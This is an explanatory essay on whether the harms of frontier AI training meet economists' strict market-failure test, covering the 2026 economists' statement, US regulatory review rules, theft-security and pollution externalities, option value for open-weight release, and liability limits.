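# Which Externalities of Frontier AI Training Pass a Strict Market-Failure Test?

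## What is a market failure, and why are economists asking for one?

A market failure occurs when voluntary exchange leads to an outcome that could be changed to benefit some people without harming anyone else, for a reason economists can identify. In the textbook case, a factory and its customers agree on a price, but the factory pollutes a river, and people downstream who had no part in the sale bear some of the cost. Many economists treat a market failure as a precondition for regulation, and presume that a new rule will do more harm than good unless someone can identify one.

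Governments are now debating whether to regulate the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters of regulation worry that a model could help cause a catastrophe, that developers race one another and skimp on safety, that outsiders cannot tell what a model can do, and that a developer who publishes a model makes it available to everyone, including criminals. It is not obvious which of these worries describe market failures in the economist's sense. In the summer of 2026, a public dispute among economists drew attention to the question.

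### The quarrel of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement on AI and the economy. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia (on leave at the AI developer Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Two days later the statement had close to 2,000 signatories. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that they ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

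In the four-sentence text, the signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that the resulting transformation could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI". The only risk they named was large-scale job displacement, and they proposed no particular rule. In the organisers' release, Korinek argued for acting quickly because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

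John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied on X that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He expanded on this on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saying that economists already have a framework for regulation. It starts from the presumption that markets work, and anyone who wants to regulate should "document a market failure, show how a regulation could fix the market failure", and then think about how regulators go wrong. In his view, nobody had taken even the first step, beyond saying that AI "could do something".

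Cochrane's case on jobs is fairly strong. He pointed to many inventions, from movable type to the tractor, that put some people out of their trades without leaving the economy short of work, and to an American unemployment rate of 4.1 percent. Ryan Bourne, the podcast's host, countered with an apparent decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane replied that graduate hiring rises and falls. Some economists and writers with no general hostility to regulation also declined to sign. Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, doubted that anyone can steer AI towards helping workers when the experts cannot predict which systems will do so. He gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who forecast the end of human radiologists shortly before a boom in their hiring and pay. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*,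 from the newsletter geekway, suggests that existing institutions might turn out to be enough.

The argument also went beyond jobs. Bourne observed that at least two signatories favour requiring developers to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must convince the Food and Drug Administration. The statement doesn't propose this, but Cochrane attacked the idea anyway, mainly for fear that governments would use the power to censor and that established firms would use it to shut out rivals.

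The demand to identify a market failure therefore came to cover two rather different policies, one about employment and one about dangerous models, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for both. The letter is only four sentences long, so its omission of a market failure is little evidence about whether one exists. Cochrane himself ranked cyberattacks and "unknown unknowns" above job losses. He proposed fixing problems as they appear, as the aviation industry did. How well that works depends on how bad the early accidents are.

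### Four ways for a market to fail

Economists usually sort market failures into four kinds. The factory on the river is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and that the price does not reflect. A more ordinary example is a driver who joins a crowded road at rush hour. She considers her own delay but ignores the few seconds she adds to everyone else's. Because every driver does the same, the road carries more cars than the drivers would choose if they could agree.

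A *public good* is something that people can use without paying and that one person's use does not diminish. Street lighting is the usual example. Each household would rather pay a share than live in the dark, but it does better still if only the neighbours pay, and a private seller cannot charge households that refuse.

*Information asymmetry* exists when one party knows something relevant that the other cannot easily verify. The standard example is the used-car market in George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose half the cars for sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, the other half are bad and worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $7,000. Owners who will not sell a sound car for less than $8,000 will keep it, so the market shrinks and a larger share of the remaining cars are bad, even though a sale at $9,000 would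 have benefited both sides.

*Market power* is a seller's ability to keep its price above cost because customers have nowhere else to go. The only petrol station for fifty miles can do this. When drivers pay the high price, it only moves money from them to the station. The waste is the trips people skip because of that price but would have made if petrol were sold at its full cost.

Job displacement fits none of these easily, which explains much of Cochrane's impatience. When a firm buys an AI system and lets staff go, the staff lose income and the firm's customers may get lower prices. Economists call such an effect, which works through wages and prices, a *pecuniary externality*. They do not count it as a market failure in itself, since one side's loss is another's gain and the economy as a whole need not produce any less. Tractors displaced farmhands in the same way. There is an exception,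 which a signatory of the statement helped to establish. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that effects through prices can be wasteful where people cannot insure against them, and workers cannot buy insurance against their trade becoming obsolete. An answer to Cochrane's demand on jobs would probably have to start with this argument, which is absent from the four-sentence statement.

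### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

The classic remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm, which the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Suppose a dye works sells each batch for $100. The first batch costs $10 to make, and each one after that costs $10 more than the last because the cheap materials run out first. Every batch also does $30 of damage to the laundries downstream. The works makes every batch that covers its own production cost, so it makes ten.

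The last three of those batches cost more than they are worth once the damage is counted. The eighth costs $80 to make and does $30 of damage, for a total of $110, but is worth only $100. The ninth loses $20 and the tenth $30, which brings the total waste to $60. If the government taxes each batch $30, the owner stops at seven, because the eighth would cost $110 with the tax. The river is still dirty, but by Pigou's reasoning this is the right outcome, because each of the seven remaining batches is worth at least its total cost, including the damage.

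An advantage of the tax is that the government needs to know only how much damage a batch does, and nothing about making dye. But it can get the damage wrong. If officials put it at $60, double the true figure, the works makes four batches and society loses $30 of net gain, which is still better than the $60 lost without a tax. If they put it at $90, the works makes a single batch and the loss is $150, so a badly set tax can be worse than no tax even when the market failure is real.

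Economists working on AI still draw on Pigou. In September 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, compared a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process, to a carbon tax or a tobacco tax. According to Zhao (赵) in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese account of the event, he saw the tax as a way to slow excessive adoption. The comparison needs a counterpart to the $30. Carbon harms third parties through the atmosphere. If a token's harm is a lower wage for someone, the externality is pecuniary, and the analogy holds only where Greenwald and Stiglitz's exception applies.

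In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase questioned whether the state was needed at all. He pointed out that harm of this kind has two sides, since the dye hurts the laundries but stopping it would hurt the works. If the two can bargain cheaply, they will find the best outcome themselves.

Suppose there is one laundry, and the dye works has every right to pollute. The works makes no profit on its tenth batch, $10 on its ninth and $20 on its eighth. The laundry would pay up to $30 to prevent each batch, so it pays the works to cut production to seven. Now suppose the laundry has a right to clean water instead. The works will buy permission for its first seven batches, each of which earns at least $30, but not for the eighth. Production is seven batches either way, so the legal right determines who pays but not how much dye is made.

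All this depends on low *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing terms and enforcing them. If the damage fell on 10,000 households instead of one laundry, each would lose a third of a cent per batch. No household would hire a lawyer over that, and a fund to pay off the works would itself be a public good, so each household would rather let the others contribute. Coase recognized this. He argued that bargaining, courts and regulators are all costly and imperfect, so one has to compare them as they actually work. Cochrane's three steps belong to the same tradition, since they require a regulator who has found a failure to show that the rule beats the alternatives.

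### What American regulators have to show

A looser version of this demand has been part of American government for decades. The governing text is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. Under it, agencies should issue only those regulations that the law requires, that are necessary to interpret the law, or that a compelling public need calls for, "such as material failures of private markets" to protect health, safety, the environment or well-being. A market failure is therefore one example of a compelling need, and compelling need is one of three grounds for regulating.

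President George W. Bush tightened the wording in *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12866 on Regulatory Planning and Review* (Federal Register, 2007), which required agencies to "identify in writing the specific market failure" but let them name some "other specific problem" instead. President Obama revoked the amendment in *Executive Order 13497* (White House, 2009).

The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued in September 2003. It requires an agency to demonstrate that a rule is necessary before proposing it. An agency that cites a market failure should describe it in words and, where feasible, in numbers, and show that intervention is likely to do more good than harm. The agency must also consider whether alternatives to a federal rule would be enough, such as antitrust enforcement, product liability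 lawsuits or state action. Circular A-4 lists externalities, market power and poor information as the main types of market failure. It also accepts other reasons for a rule, including unfair distribution, privacy and personal freedom, if the agency can show a compelling social purpose.

The 2003 circular set a "particularly demanding burden of proof" for certain kinds of rule. These include uniform quality standards where voluntary standards or disclosure would do, and controls on entry into production, except where such controls are indispensable to health and safety. The circular's example of the exception is the test that commercial pilots must pass. Susan Dudley, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, reproduces the passage in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). A licence to release an AI model looks very like a control on entry, so its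 supporters would have to argue that licensing frontier models is indispensable to health and safety, as testing pilots is.

The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. Dudley thought the new version gave agencies too much room to intervene, and objected that it applied a "well-functioning" standard to markets but not to governments. President Trump, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), ordered OMB to restore the 2003 text, and OMB did so early that year.

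The switch changes how agencies would count a large AI accident. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version used a default discount rate of 2 percent a year and recommended a global point of view. The 2003 version emphasizes effects on Americans and uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. A loss of $100 billion ten years from now has a present value of about $82 billion at 2 percent, $74 billion at 3 percent and $51 billion at 7 percent.

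Current guidance is closer to Cochrane's position than the order itself is. Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, told independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission not to assume that a market failure exists or that one policy corrects it. Identifying a potential failure "is only an initial step", and agencies should then estimate its extent. Clark added that an analyst who finds large net benefits but no failure may have left out some costs. Dudley cites a similar judgment by 19 specialists in regulatory analysis, who expected rules that identify no underlying failure to yield lower net benefits. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but the reasoning is reasonable because, without a failure, it is hard to see why buyers and sellers had not already captured the gains.

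Cochrane is asking for more than the law requires, because a market failure is not a legal requirement. Agencies still work under Clinton's order, and OIRA's July 2026 list of pending rules, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, classifies them by the order's threshold of $100 million in annual effects. An agency can satisfy the order by showing that a statute requires the rule. Congress can pass such a statute for any reason the Constitution permits, and the order does not bind the states.

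Some advocates of free markets have doubted whether even the economist's version is demanding enough. While the 2003 circular was still a draft, one critic complained in the Cato Institute's *Planners Paradox* that it let agencies offer weaker reasons than a market failure. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on OMB's Draft Report to Congress* (2003), Fred Smith worried instead that officials who compare reality with a perfectly competitive market will find imperfections everywhere. Smith has a point, since rush-hour congestion is a market failure too, and few people want a federal agency to approve each driver's trip. A strict test must also consider how large the effect is and whether charging for it would change what anyone does.

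### Training, weights and release

Applying such a test to AI requires knowing roughly what developers do. A *training run* starts with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds it text, computer code and images. The network predicts the next piece of this data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer then trains the network further on worked problems and on feedback about its answers, which turns it into an assistant that follows requests.

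The finished numbers are the model's *weights*. They fit in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it to behave differently. In an ordinary *deployment*, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model through an app or a paid connection, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and switch the model off. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. The developer cannot then withdraw the copies, and people who have them can train away the model's built-in refusals.

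Developers pay nearly all of a frontier model's cost before it has any customers. On the podcast, Cochrane described a business with a very large fixed cost, a low cost for each further use, and a product with a half-life of about six months. If a model loses half its value in six months, starting the day training ends, an extra month of safety testing costs the developer about 11 percent of the model's value. The developer bears that whole loss, but some of the accidents the testing might prevent would harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

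## What would a strict test require?

Another way to describe a market failure is as a worthwhile trade that nobody makes, as Dourado does in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012). Analysts can only infer such a failure, because nobody can observe a trade that never took place. In Dourado's example, a fan at a baseball game stands up to follow a long hit, the fan behind has to stand too, and soon the whole section is standing with no better view than before. This is a market failure only if the fans would rather sit, and Dourado notes that some people jump up even when they watch at home.

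A strict test lists what has to be true for the inference to hold. For AI, the missing trade would be one in which people whom a model might injure pay its developer to take more care. Someone outside the developer's dealings must face a harm they would pay to avoid, and the payment must change what the developer does. The extra care must be worth more than it costs, and judging this requires evidence of how often the harm happens and how large it is. Because thousands of strangers cannot negotiate this deal themselves, a rule has to replace it, and the rule must do better than whatever would happen without it.

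A strict test has four requirements: a named harm and victim, an incentive gap at the margin, evidence that the harm occurs and how large it is, and a remedy that does better than the real alternative. The first three break down Cochrane's demand to "document a market failure," and the fourth keeps his demand for a working rule. If any requirement is unmet, no one has yet identified a trade worth making.

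### Who bears the harm, and at what stage?

A strict test would have to identify who is harmed and when, so the general claim that AI is dangerous is not enough. The timing matters because a government could intervene when a developer trains a model, uses it internally to write code and run experiments, deploys it to customers, or, in some cases, releases the weights. A rule at the wrong stage burdens harmless activity and may miss the harm.

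When a customer uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, the harm arises at deployment, while the developer still controls the model. A rule on training would delay every honest use to prevent something a later rule could stop. If the worry is criminals who download published weights, the last chance to act comes just before publication, so a rule on release is enough.

A rule on deployment comes too late to prevent theft, because the model file can be stolen before the developer has sold or published anything. It also comes too late to prevent damage that a model might do inside the developer's own computer systems during internal use. Air pollution from a training site comes from training itself, so the neighbours breathe it even if the developer deletes the model the next day.

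A rule on training is warranted if the harm occurs during training, or if training creates a hazard that no later rule could stop. Even then, the rule can be narrow. For example, the risk of theft is a reason to require good security before the model weights exist, but not obviously a reason to make developers ask permission to train.

One argument for acting earlier is that early technical choices persist long after their risks become clear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, makes this argument from the history of the internet. Some precautions, such as leaving dangerous material out of the data, are also possible only in training. But a government can usually set a standard for the finished model and let the developer decide how to meet it, by changing the training data or in some other way. The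 argument for regulating training directly is strong only where a test of the finished model would come too late or miss the problem.

### Would the developer have done it anyway?

Many effects on outsiders give no reason to intervene, including a large group called pecuniary effects, such as the tractor's effect on farmhands. Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) separated these from technological effects, in which one party's activity directly changes what another can produce or enjoy. *A Tale of Two Externalities* gives the example of pollution that settles on a winery's grapes, which is technological because the same vines now yield less wine.

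The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Are Network Externalities a New Source of Market Failure?* (1995), recall that Pigou at first mistakenly counted it as a cost to society when one person's purchase raised the price for other buyers. If one more person buys shoes and the price rises, every other buyer pays more, but his critics answered that the extra money goes to the shoemakers, so buyers lose what sellers gain. Nearly every purchase moves some price a little, so a government that corrected such effects would have to tax or subsidize almost every market.

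Several complaints about frontier AI concern pecuniary losses. A developer whose model loses half its value when a rival launches a better one has suffered such a loss, as has a university laboratory that can no longer afford chips. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that answering ChatGPT's queries alone would take at least 120,000 top-end chips, costing $3.6 billion, and they object that such sums shut out academics and small companies. That may be a reason to subsidize research or look for market power, but a high price for something scarce is not in itself a market failure. Scitovsky did allow that price effects matter when firms plan investments that pay off only if others invest too, since firms cannot infer from today's prices what others will build.

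Other effects are physical and real but still give no reason to act. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, distinguished external effects that would change the outcome if the parties bargained over them from effects that would not. Lynne Kiesling illustrates this in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure II* with a keen gardener whose flowers delight the whole street. A neighbour offers the gardener $20 in thanks. If the money would not lead the gardener to plant more, the neighbour's delight is still a real external benefit, but the payment is only a gift.

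Another tray of flowers might cost $60 and be worth $30 to the gardener, who already has plenty, and $20 to the neighbour. Its total value of $50 is less than its cost, so nobody should plant it. If the tray were worth $45 to the gardener, the total would be $65. The gardener would not buy it alone, but would with a $20 payment, for a net gain of $5. Economists call the benefit in the $30 case *inframarginal*, meaning that it exists but pricing it would not change the gardener's decision.

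Dourado applied this to computer security. Offsetting Behaviour's *Inducing failure* (2012) summarizes the argument that most people have enough reason of their own to install security software, so they need not buy too little protection even if they have no reason to care that an infected computer can send spam to strangers. Their security software benefits those strangers too.

A frontier developer has a lot to lose from a break-in. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $10 billion in lost business and cost outsiders $2 billion, say through attacks the thieves carry out with the model. The developer can choose among several security measures, each costing $1 billion.

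| Cut in the chance of theft | Gain to developer | Gain to outsiders | Total gain | Does the developer buy it? | Is it worth $1bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | $2.0bn | $0.40bn | $2.40bn | Yes | Yes |
| 9 points | $0.9bn | $0.18bn | $1.08bn | No | Yes |
| 5 points | $0.5bn | $0.10bn | $0.60bn | No | No |

The measure that cuts the risk by 20 points gives outsiders $400 million of free protection. The developer buys it for its own benefit, so a law requiring it would add only paperwork. The 5-point measure costs more than it is worth to the developer and outsiders combined. Only the 9-point measure shows a market failure. It costs $1 billion and is worth $1.08 billion in total, but the developer turns it down, so society loses $80 million.

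More generally, let theft cost the developer *D* and outsiders *E*. A measure costing *c* is worthwhile overall, but not for the developer, when it cuts the chance of theft by more than *c*/(*D* + *E*) but less than *c*/*D*. With these figures, that range is 8.3 to 10 percentage points, which covers a small share of the measures a developer might consider. If the thieves could do $100 billion of damage to outsiders, the range would be 0.9 to 10 points, and the developer would turn down many worthwhile precautions. The size of the outside harm relative to the developer's own loss therefore matters more than whether an outside harm exists.

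All this assumes that the developer knows its own risks. A developer who wrongly thought that the 20-point measure would cut the risk by only 8 points would reject it, against its own interest. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, a peer review of the 2023 circular, accepts that such mistakes can make markets inefficient. But he doubts that regulators are reliably less biased, and he wants agencies to report the benefits of correcting people's mistakes separately from the benefits of correcting ordinary market failures. Overconfidence at an AI company might be a good reason to worry, but a government that acts on it has to show that its risk estimates are better than the company's.

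### How good must the numbers be?

The $80 million gain is sensitive to the estimates used. If the theft would cost outsiders $1 billion instead of $2 billion, the 9-point measure is worth only $990 million, which is less than its $1 billion cost, so nobody should buy it. The same is true if the measure cuts the risk by only 8 points, which makes it worth $960 million. Because a small change in an estimate can make an apparent market failure disappear, a strict test requires evidence of a harm's size as well as its existence.

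Rough bounds are often enough. If outsiders stood to lose somewhere between $20 billion and $200 billion, the 9-point measure would be worth buying at either end. But security regulators have often not produced such bounds. In *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) contrast these regulators with competition authorities, who generally do legal and economic work before they block a merger. In cybersecurity, they write, there is "still substantial homework to be done". Dourado made the same complaint 13 years earlier.

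A strict test should check whether people have already dealt with the problem themselves. In 1952 the economist James Meade argued that beekeepers and apple growers benefit each other without payment, because bees pollinate the orchards and blossom feeds the bees, and that one side or the other would need a subsidy. Economists repeated the example for about 20 years before Steven Cheung interviewed beekeepers and farmers and found that growers routinely paid for pollination, at rates that varied with the season and the crop. The equivalent check for AI would be to find out what security measures developers' investors, insurers and large customers already demand in their contracts.

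### Compared with what?

A market failure that survives these checks still might not justify a rule. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in invention, so government or some other non-profit body should finance it. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized this argument for comparing real firms with an ideal. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow to a skating judge who sees faults in one skater's performance and awards the prize to the other without watching them.

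Demsetz found three mistakes in the approach. The first is to assume that a government would do better without examining how it behaves. The second is to call an arrangement inefficient because it falls short of an alternative that would be free. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls that inefficient. Similarly, a developer that stops testing before it is certain a model is safe has not necessarily tested too little, since more tests take money and time. The third is to treat ordinary human caution or carelessness as a defect that policy could remove. Demsetz pointed out that officials also dislike risk, especially the risk of losing the next election.

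Taken too far, Demsetz's argument implies that no market ever fails, because the cost of making a trade would explain every missing trade. Even people downstream of a dye works would have no grounds for complaint. Demsetz's own method avoids this, because it compares the market with other institutions that might achieve the same result at lower cost. A single pollution standard, for example, may cost far less than bargaining among 10,000 households. The same comparison applies to critics of regulation. Listing regulators' blunders doesn't show that an unregulated market does better, just as Arrow had not shown that it does worse.

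Without a new rule, frontier AI developers would still be subject to environmental statutes and the law of negligence, contract, fraud and theft, and would still take precautions to protect their reputations. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law are enough, and that special laws for new technologies tend to entrench established firms and suppress experiments. A new AI rule has to improve on this background by more than the rule costs. In the theft example, a security mandate that costs $100 million to write, monitor and obey would fail this test, because the gain is only $80 million.

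American courts have been moving towards a similar demand. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe, 2026) collects rulings that require agencies to weigh costs against benefits unless the statute forbids it. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court said that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. In 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a Federal Trade Commission rule that had tripled the cost of notifying the agency about mergers, partly because the commission had not considered less burdensome options. Graham and Noe both worked in the White House office that reviews regulations and favour this trend, but the rulings are clear. An agency that regulated AI training under a loosely worded statute would probably have to meet something like the fourth requirement in court, even though no law obliges it to name a market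 failure.

### An easy case: turbines and electricity bills

A strict test would be of little use if nothing could pass it, but air pollution from training sites should pass easily. The largest data centers need more electricity than the local grid can supply at short notice, so some developers burn natural gas in turbines on site. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles that aggravate asthma and shorten lives. The harm falls on people who live downwind and occurs while the training runs.

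The incentive gap is also clear. Suppose, in round numbers, that a site emits 400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, each ton does $15,000 of health damage, and equipment that removes 90% of the emissions costs $2 million a year. The equipment would prevent $5.4 million of harm a year, but the developer would capture almost none of that benefit. Unlike the owner of a valuable file, the developer has very little private reason to take the precaution, so the external harm is not inframarginal.

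Researchers have begun to apply decades of evidence on the health effects of air pollution to AI. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined projections of data-center electricity use with an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) model that estimates the illness and deaths caused by emissions. Its upper estimate of the public health cost of American data centers is about $20 billion a year by 2030. That figure covers every data center in the country, including pollution from the distant power stations that supply them, so training accounts for only part of it. It does not isolate on-site turbines, whose harm depends heavily on how many people live nearby. But under almost any plausible assumptions, the harm from turbines at a large site in a city is great enough to justify filters.

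Existing law already provides a remedy for local air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, a site that could emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally counts as a "major" source and needs an operating permit. Large new plants must usually also get a permit before construction and install the best available controls. Bornstein and Bedi compare the 100-ton threshold with their calculation that ChatGPT's queries cause about 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a day. The comparison is misleading because the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that carbon dioxide alone cannot make a source "major". Carbon emissions are still an externality, but the permit system mainly covers pollutants that hurt people nearby.

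The difficulty in practice has been enforcement. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran turbines for its training cluster without an air permit, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. In the spring of 2025, environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs and argued that the exemption did not apply. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15. The market failure here is real, and the appropriate response is to apply an existing statute. A law about AI would add nothing, because the pollution does the same harm to people's lungs whether the electricity trains a model or smelts aluminium.

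The choice of remedy matters even when everyone agrees on the harm. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposed tax of 5.2 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centers use. They object that it would penalize sites running on clean power and encourage companies to move elsewhere. They propose a tradable cap on computation instead, but unless regulators gave extra allowances to users of clean power, the cap would also penalize computation that runs on hydroelectricity, which doesn't pollute the air. A charge on the pollutant itself would avoid penalizing clean power.

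Higher electricity bills are a more common complaint than dirty air, and they need more careful analysis. Suppose a new data center raises the regional price of power by one cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $100 more, and 100,000 such households together pay $10 million more. If existing power stations earn more for the same electricity, that $10 million is a transfer from the households to the stations' owners. It may be unfair, and a legislature may compensate the households, but it is a pecuniary effect, like the more expensive shoes.

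Liebowitz and Margolis explain when a price rise does point to waste. If shoes become more expensive because leather does, the answer depends on why leather became more expensive. Scarcity only moves money to the owners of good leather, but congestion among tanneries is wasteful because each new order imposes real costs that nobody is charged for. In electricity, the waste probably comes from how utilities recover the cost of new lines and power stations. Suppose a utility spends $50 million to connect a data center that is worth $40 million to its owner, charges the owner $20 million, and spreads the other $30 million across everyone's bills. The owner goes ahead, and society loses $10 million. Society also loses if a utility builds a power station for a data center that never opens and the other customers pay for it. In both cases, the remedy is for the utility to charge new customers the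 costs they cause, which any state utility commission can require without taking a view on AI.

### Must the harm already have happened?

Turbine pollution has a long record of victims, but most of the gravest harms feared from frontier models do not. How much proof a strict test should require for these harms is disputed. A lawmaker could wait for a harm to occur before acting on it, or could accept a documented mechanism by which it would occur.

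When Bourne and Cochrane discussed dangers other than job losses in *AI Must We Act Now*, Cochrane defended fixing problems as they appear. He said that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, and that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He had made the same argument in an earlier Hoover Institution essay, where he asked when any regulator or expert had correctly predicted the social effects of a new technology, and observed that most regulation arrives "as we gain experience". The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, likewise objected to the economists' statement in July because it sought action on a risk that FEE said had not yet materialized.

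Delay can also do real harm. Cochrane blames vague fears for delaying genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States by a generation. If AI brings cheaper medicine or faster growth, people who go without these benefits in the meantime are harmed too, though nobody will be able to identify them.

The classic reply comes from Arrow, whom Demsetz had criticized, and Anthony Fisher. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered wild land that someone could develop but never restore. If people will learn more about the land's value later, leaving it alone today has the benefit of keeping the choice open. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits this benefit, which economists call *option value*. It exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

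Publishing a model's weights can pass a standard cost-benefit test and still be worth delaying. Suppose publication today would bring $2 billion of benefits in the first year. After that, it would bring another $20 billion if the model is harmless, which has a 90 percent chance, and cause $50 billion of damage if it is not. Publishing today is worth $2 billion + $18 billion − $5 billion = $15 billion on average, so it passes the test. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is harmless, the developer could wait and publish only if it is. Waiting gives up the first $2 billion but avoids the expected $5 billion of damage, so it is worth $18 billion on average, $3 billion more than publishing today.

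The conclusion depends on whether a mistake can be undone and whether testing before release can reveal the danger. If the developer could recall every copy after a year, before any damage began, publishing today would be worth $20 billion and there would be no reason to wait. If only real-world use reveals the danger, the developer learns nothing during the year of delay, and waiting is worth $13 billion, less than the $15 billion from publishing at once.

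The economist Joshua Gans makes this second point with a formal model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). When regulators learn by watching people use AI, the best policy is usually to speed up adoption, particularly if they can reverse it. Cochrane's aeroplane example fits these conditions well, because each early crash killed a few people, taught engineers something, and left the industry free to change its designs. A published file or a mass-casualty attack fits them badly, because nobody can undo either one. So wait-and-see is a good default for most harms from deployed models but a poor one for irreversible harms. Rules can also be hard to reverse, as the nuclear example suggests, which is an argument for giving precautionary rules an expiry date.

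Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers can rely on evidence beyond observed harm, including historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. The principle is sound, but the example makes it look easier to apply to AI than it is. Physicists could calculate the energy of a chain reaction from measured quantities, but no comparable theory predicts what damage an AI model will do, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of testing models as immature.

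A mechanism can also sound more convincing than it is. For example, a criminal might obtain a model, get past its safeguards, receive correct instructions, carry them out and escape detection. If each of these five steps has an even chance of success given the ones before, all five succeed about 3 percent of the time. That may still be alarming if the loss is enormous, though how to treat very large, very rare losses is a separate problem. To count as documented, a mechanism should have evidence for each step, preferably from separate sources. The evidence should also establish how much the model adds to what the criminal could already do with a search engine, which Bommasani and colleagues call the marginal risk.

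Some scholars think applying a market-failure test to AI is misconceived. Potts (2025), in *Governing Hyperobjects*, grants that the market-failure framework has worked well in many fields but argues that it has "profound limitations" when applied to AI. He calls AI a *hyperobject*, the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for things, such as global warming, that are too vast and entangled to observe whole or control from outside. A regulator needs a bounded target, a chain of cause and effect, and someone to hold responsible, and Potts believes that AI as a whole offers none of these. He would replace regulation with shared rules that people and machines develop together, partly by writing them into software.

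His description doesn't fit a training run, which takes place in particular buildings, uses chips that somebody bought, and is run by an identifiable company. It may fit the spread of AI through an entire economy. Potts concedes that any single AI system is easy to localize and regulate as an ordinary object. Global warming also weakens his case, because economists' standard remedy, a charge on each ton of carbon from each identifiable source, doesn't require understanding the whole climate. His point about measurement is stronger. If nobody can trace a harm to a particular developer, the evidence requirement will be hard to meet, and a rule that would have done some good may fail the strict test.

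The amount of proof required should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do and on what the proposed rule would do. For harms that a developer can stop and pay for, it is reasonable to wait until they occur, because the developer can pay for the early cases and people can learn from them. For irreversible harms, a mechanism with evidence at each step should be enough, provided that people would learn something during a delay or that the precaution is cheap. For these harms, a duty to report accidents needs less support than a licensing requirement for training. Bommasani and colleagues favour lighter measures such as reporting systems, access for outside testers and published safety information, partly because these would produce the evidence that everyone says is missing. A licensing requirement can stop a valuable model altogether, so its advocates need good evidence about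 both the size of the harm and the licensing office's ability to recognize a dangerous model.

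## Would a developer pay for a catastrophe it caused?

The theft example left out lawsuits. If thieves used a stolen model to do $2 billion of damage, the victims might sue the developer for guarding it badly. A developer that expected to pay for all of that damage would take every worthwhile precaution. Liability can therefore close an incentive gap, but only if the developer can afford to pay.

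Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell observed that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than its assets.

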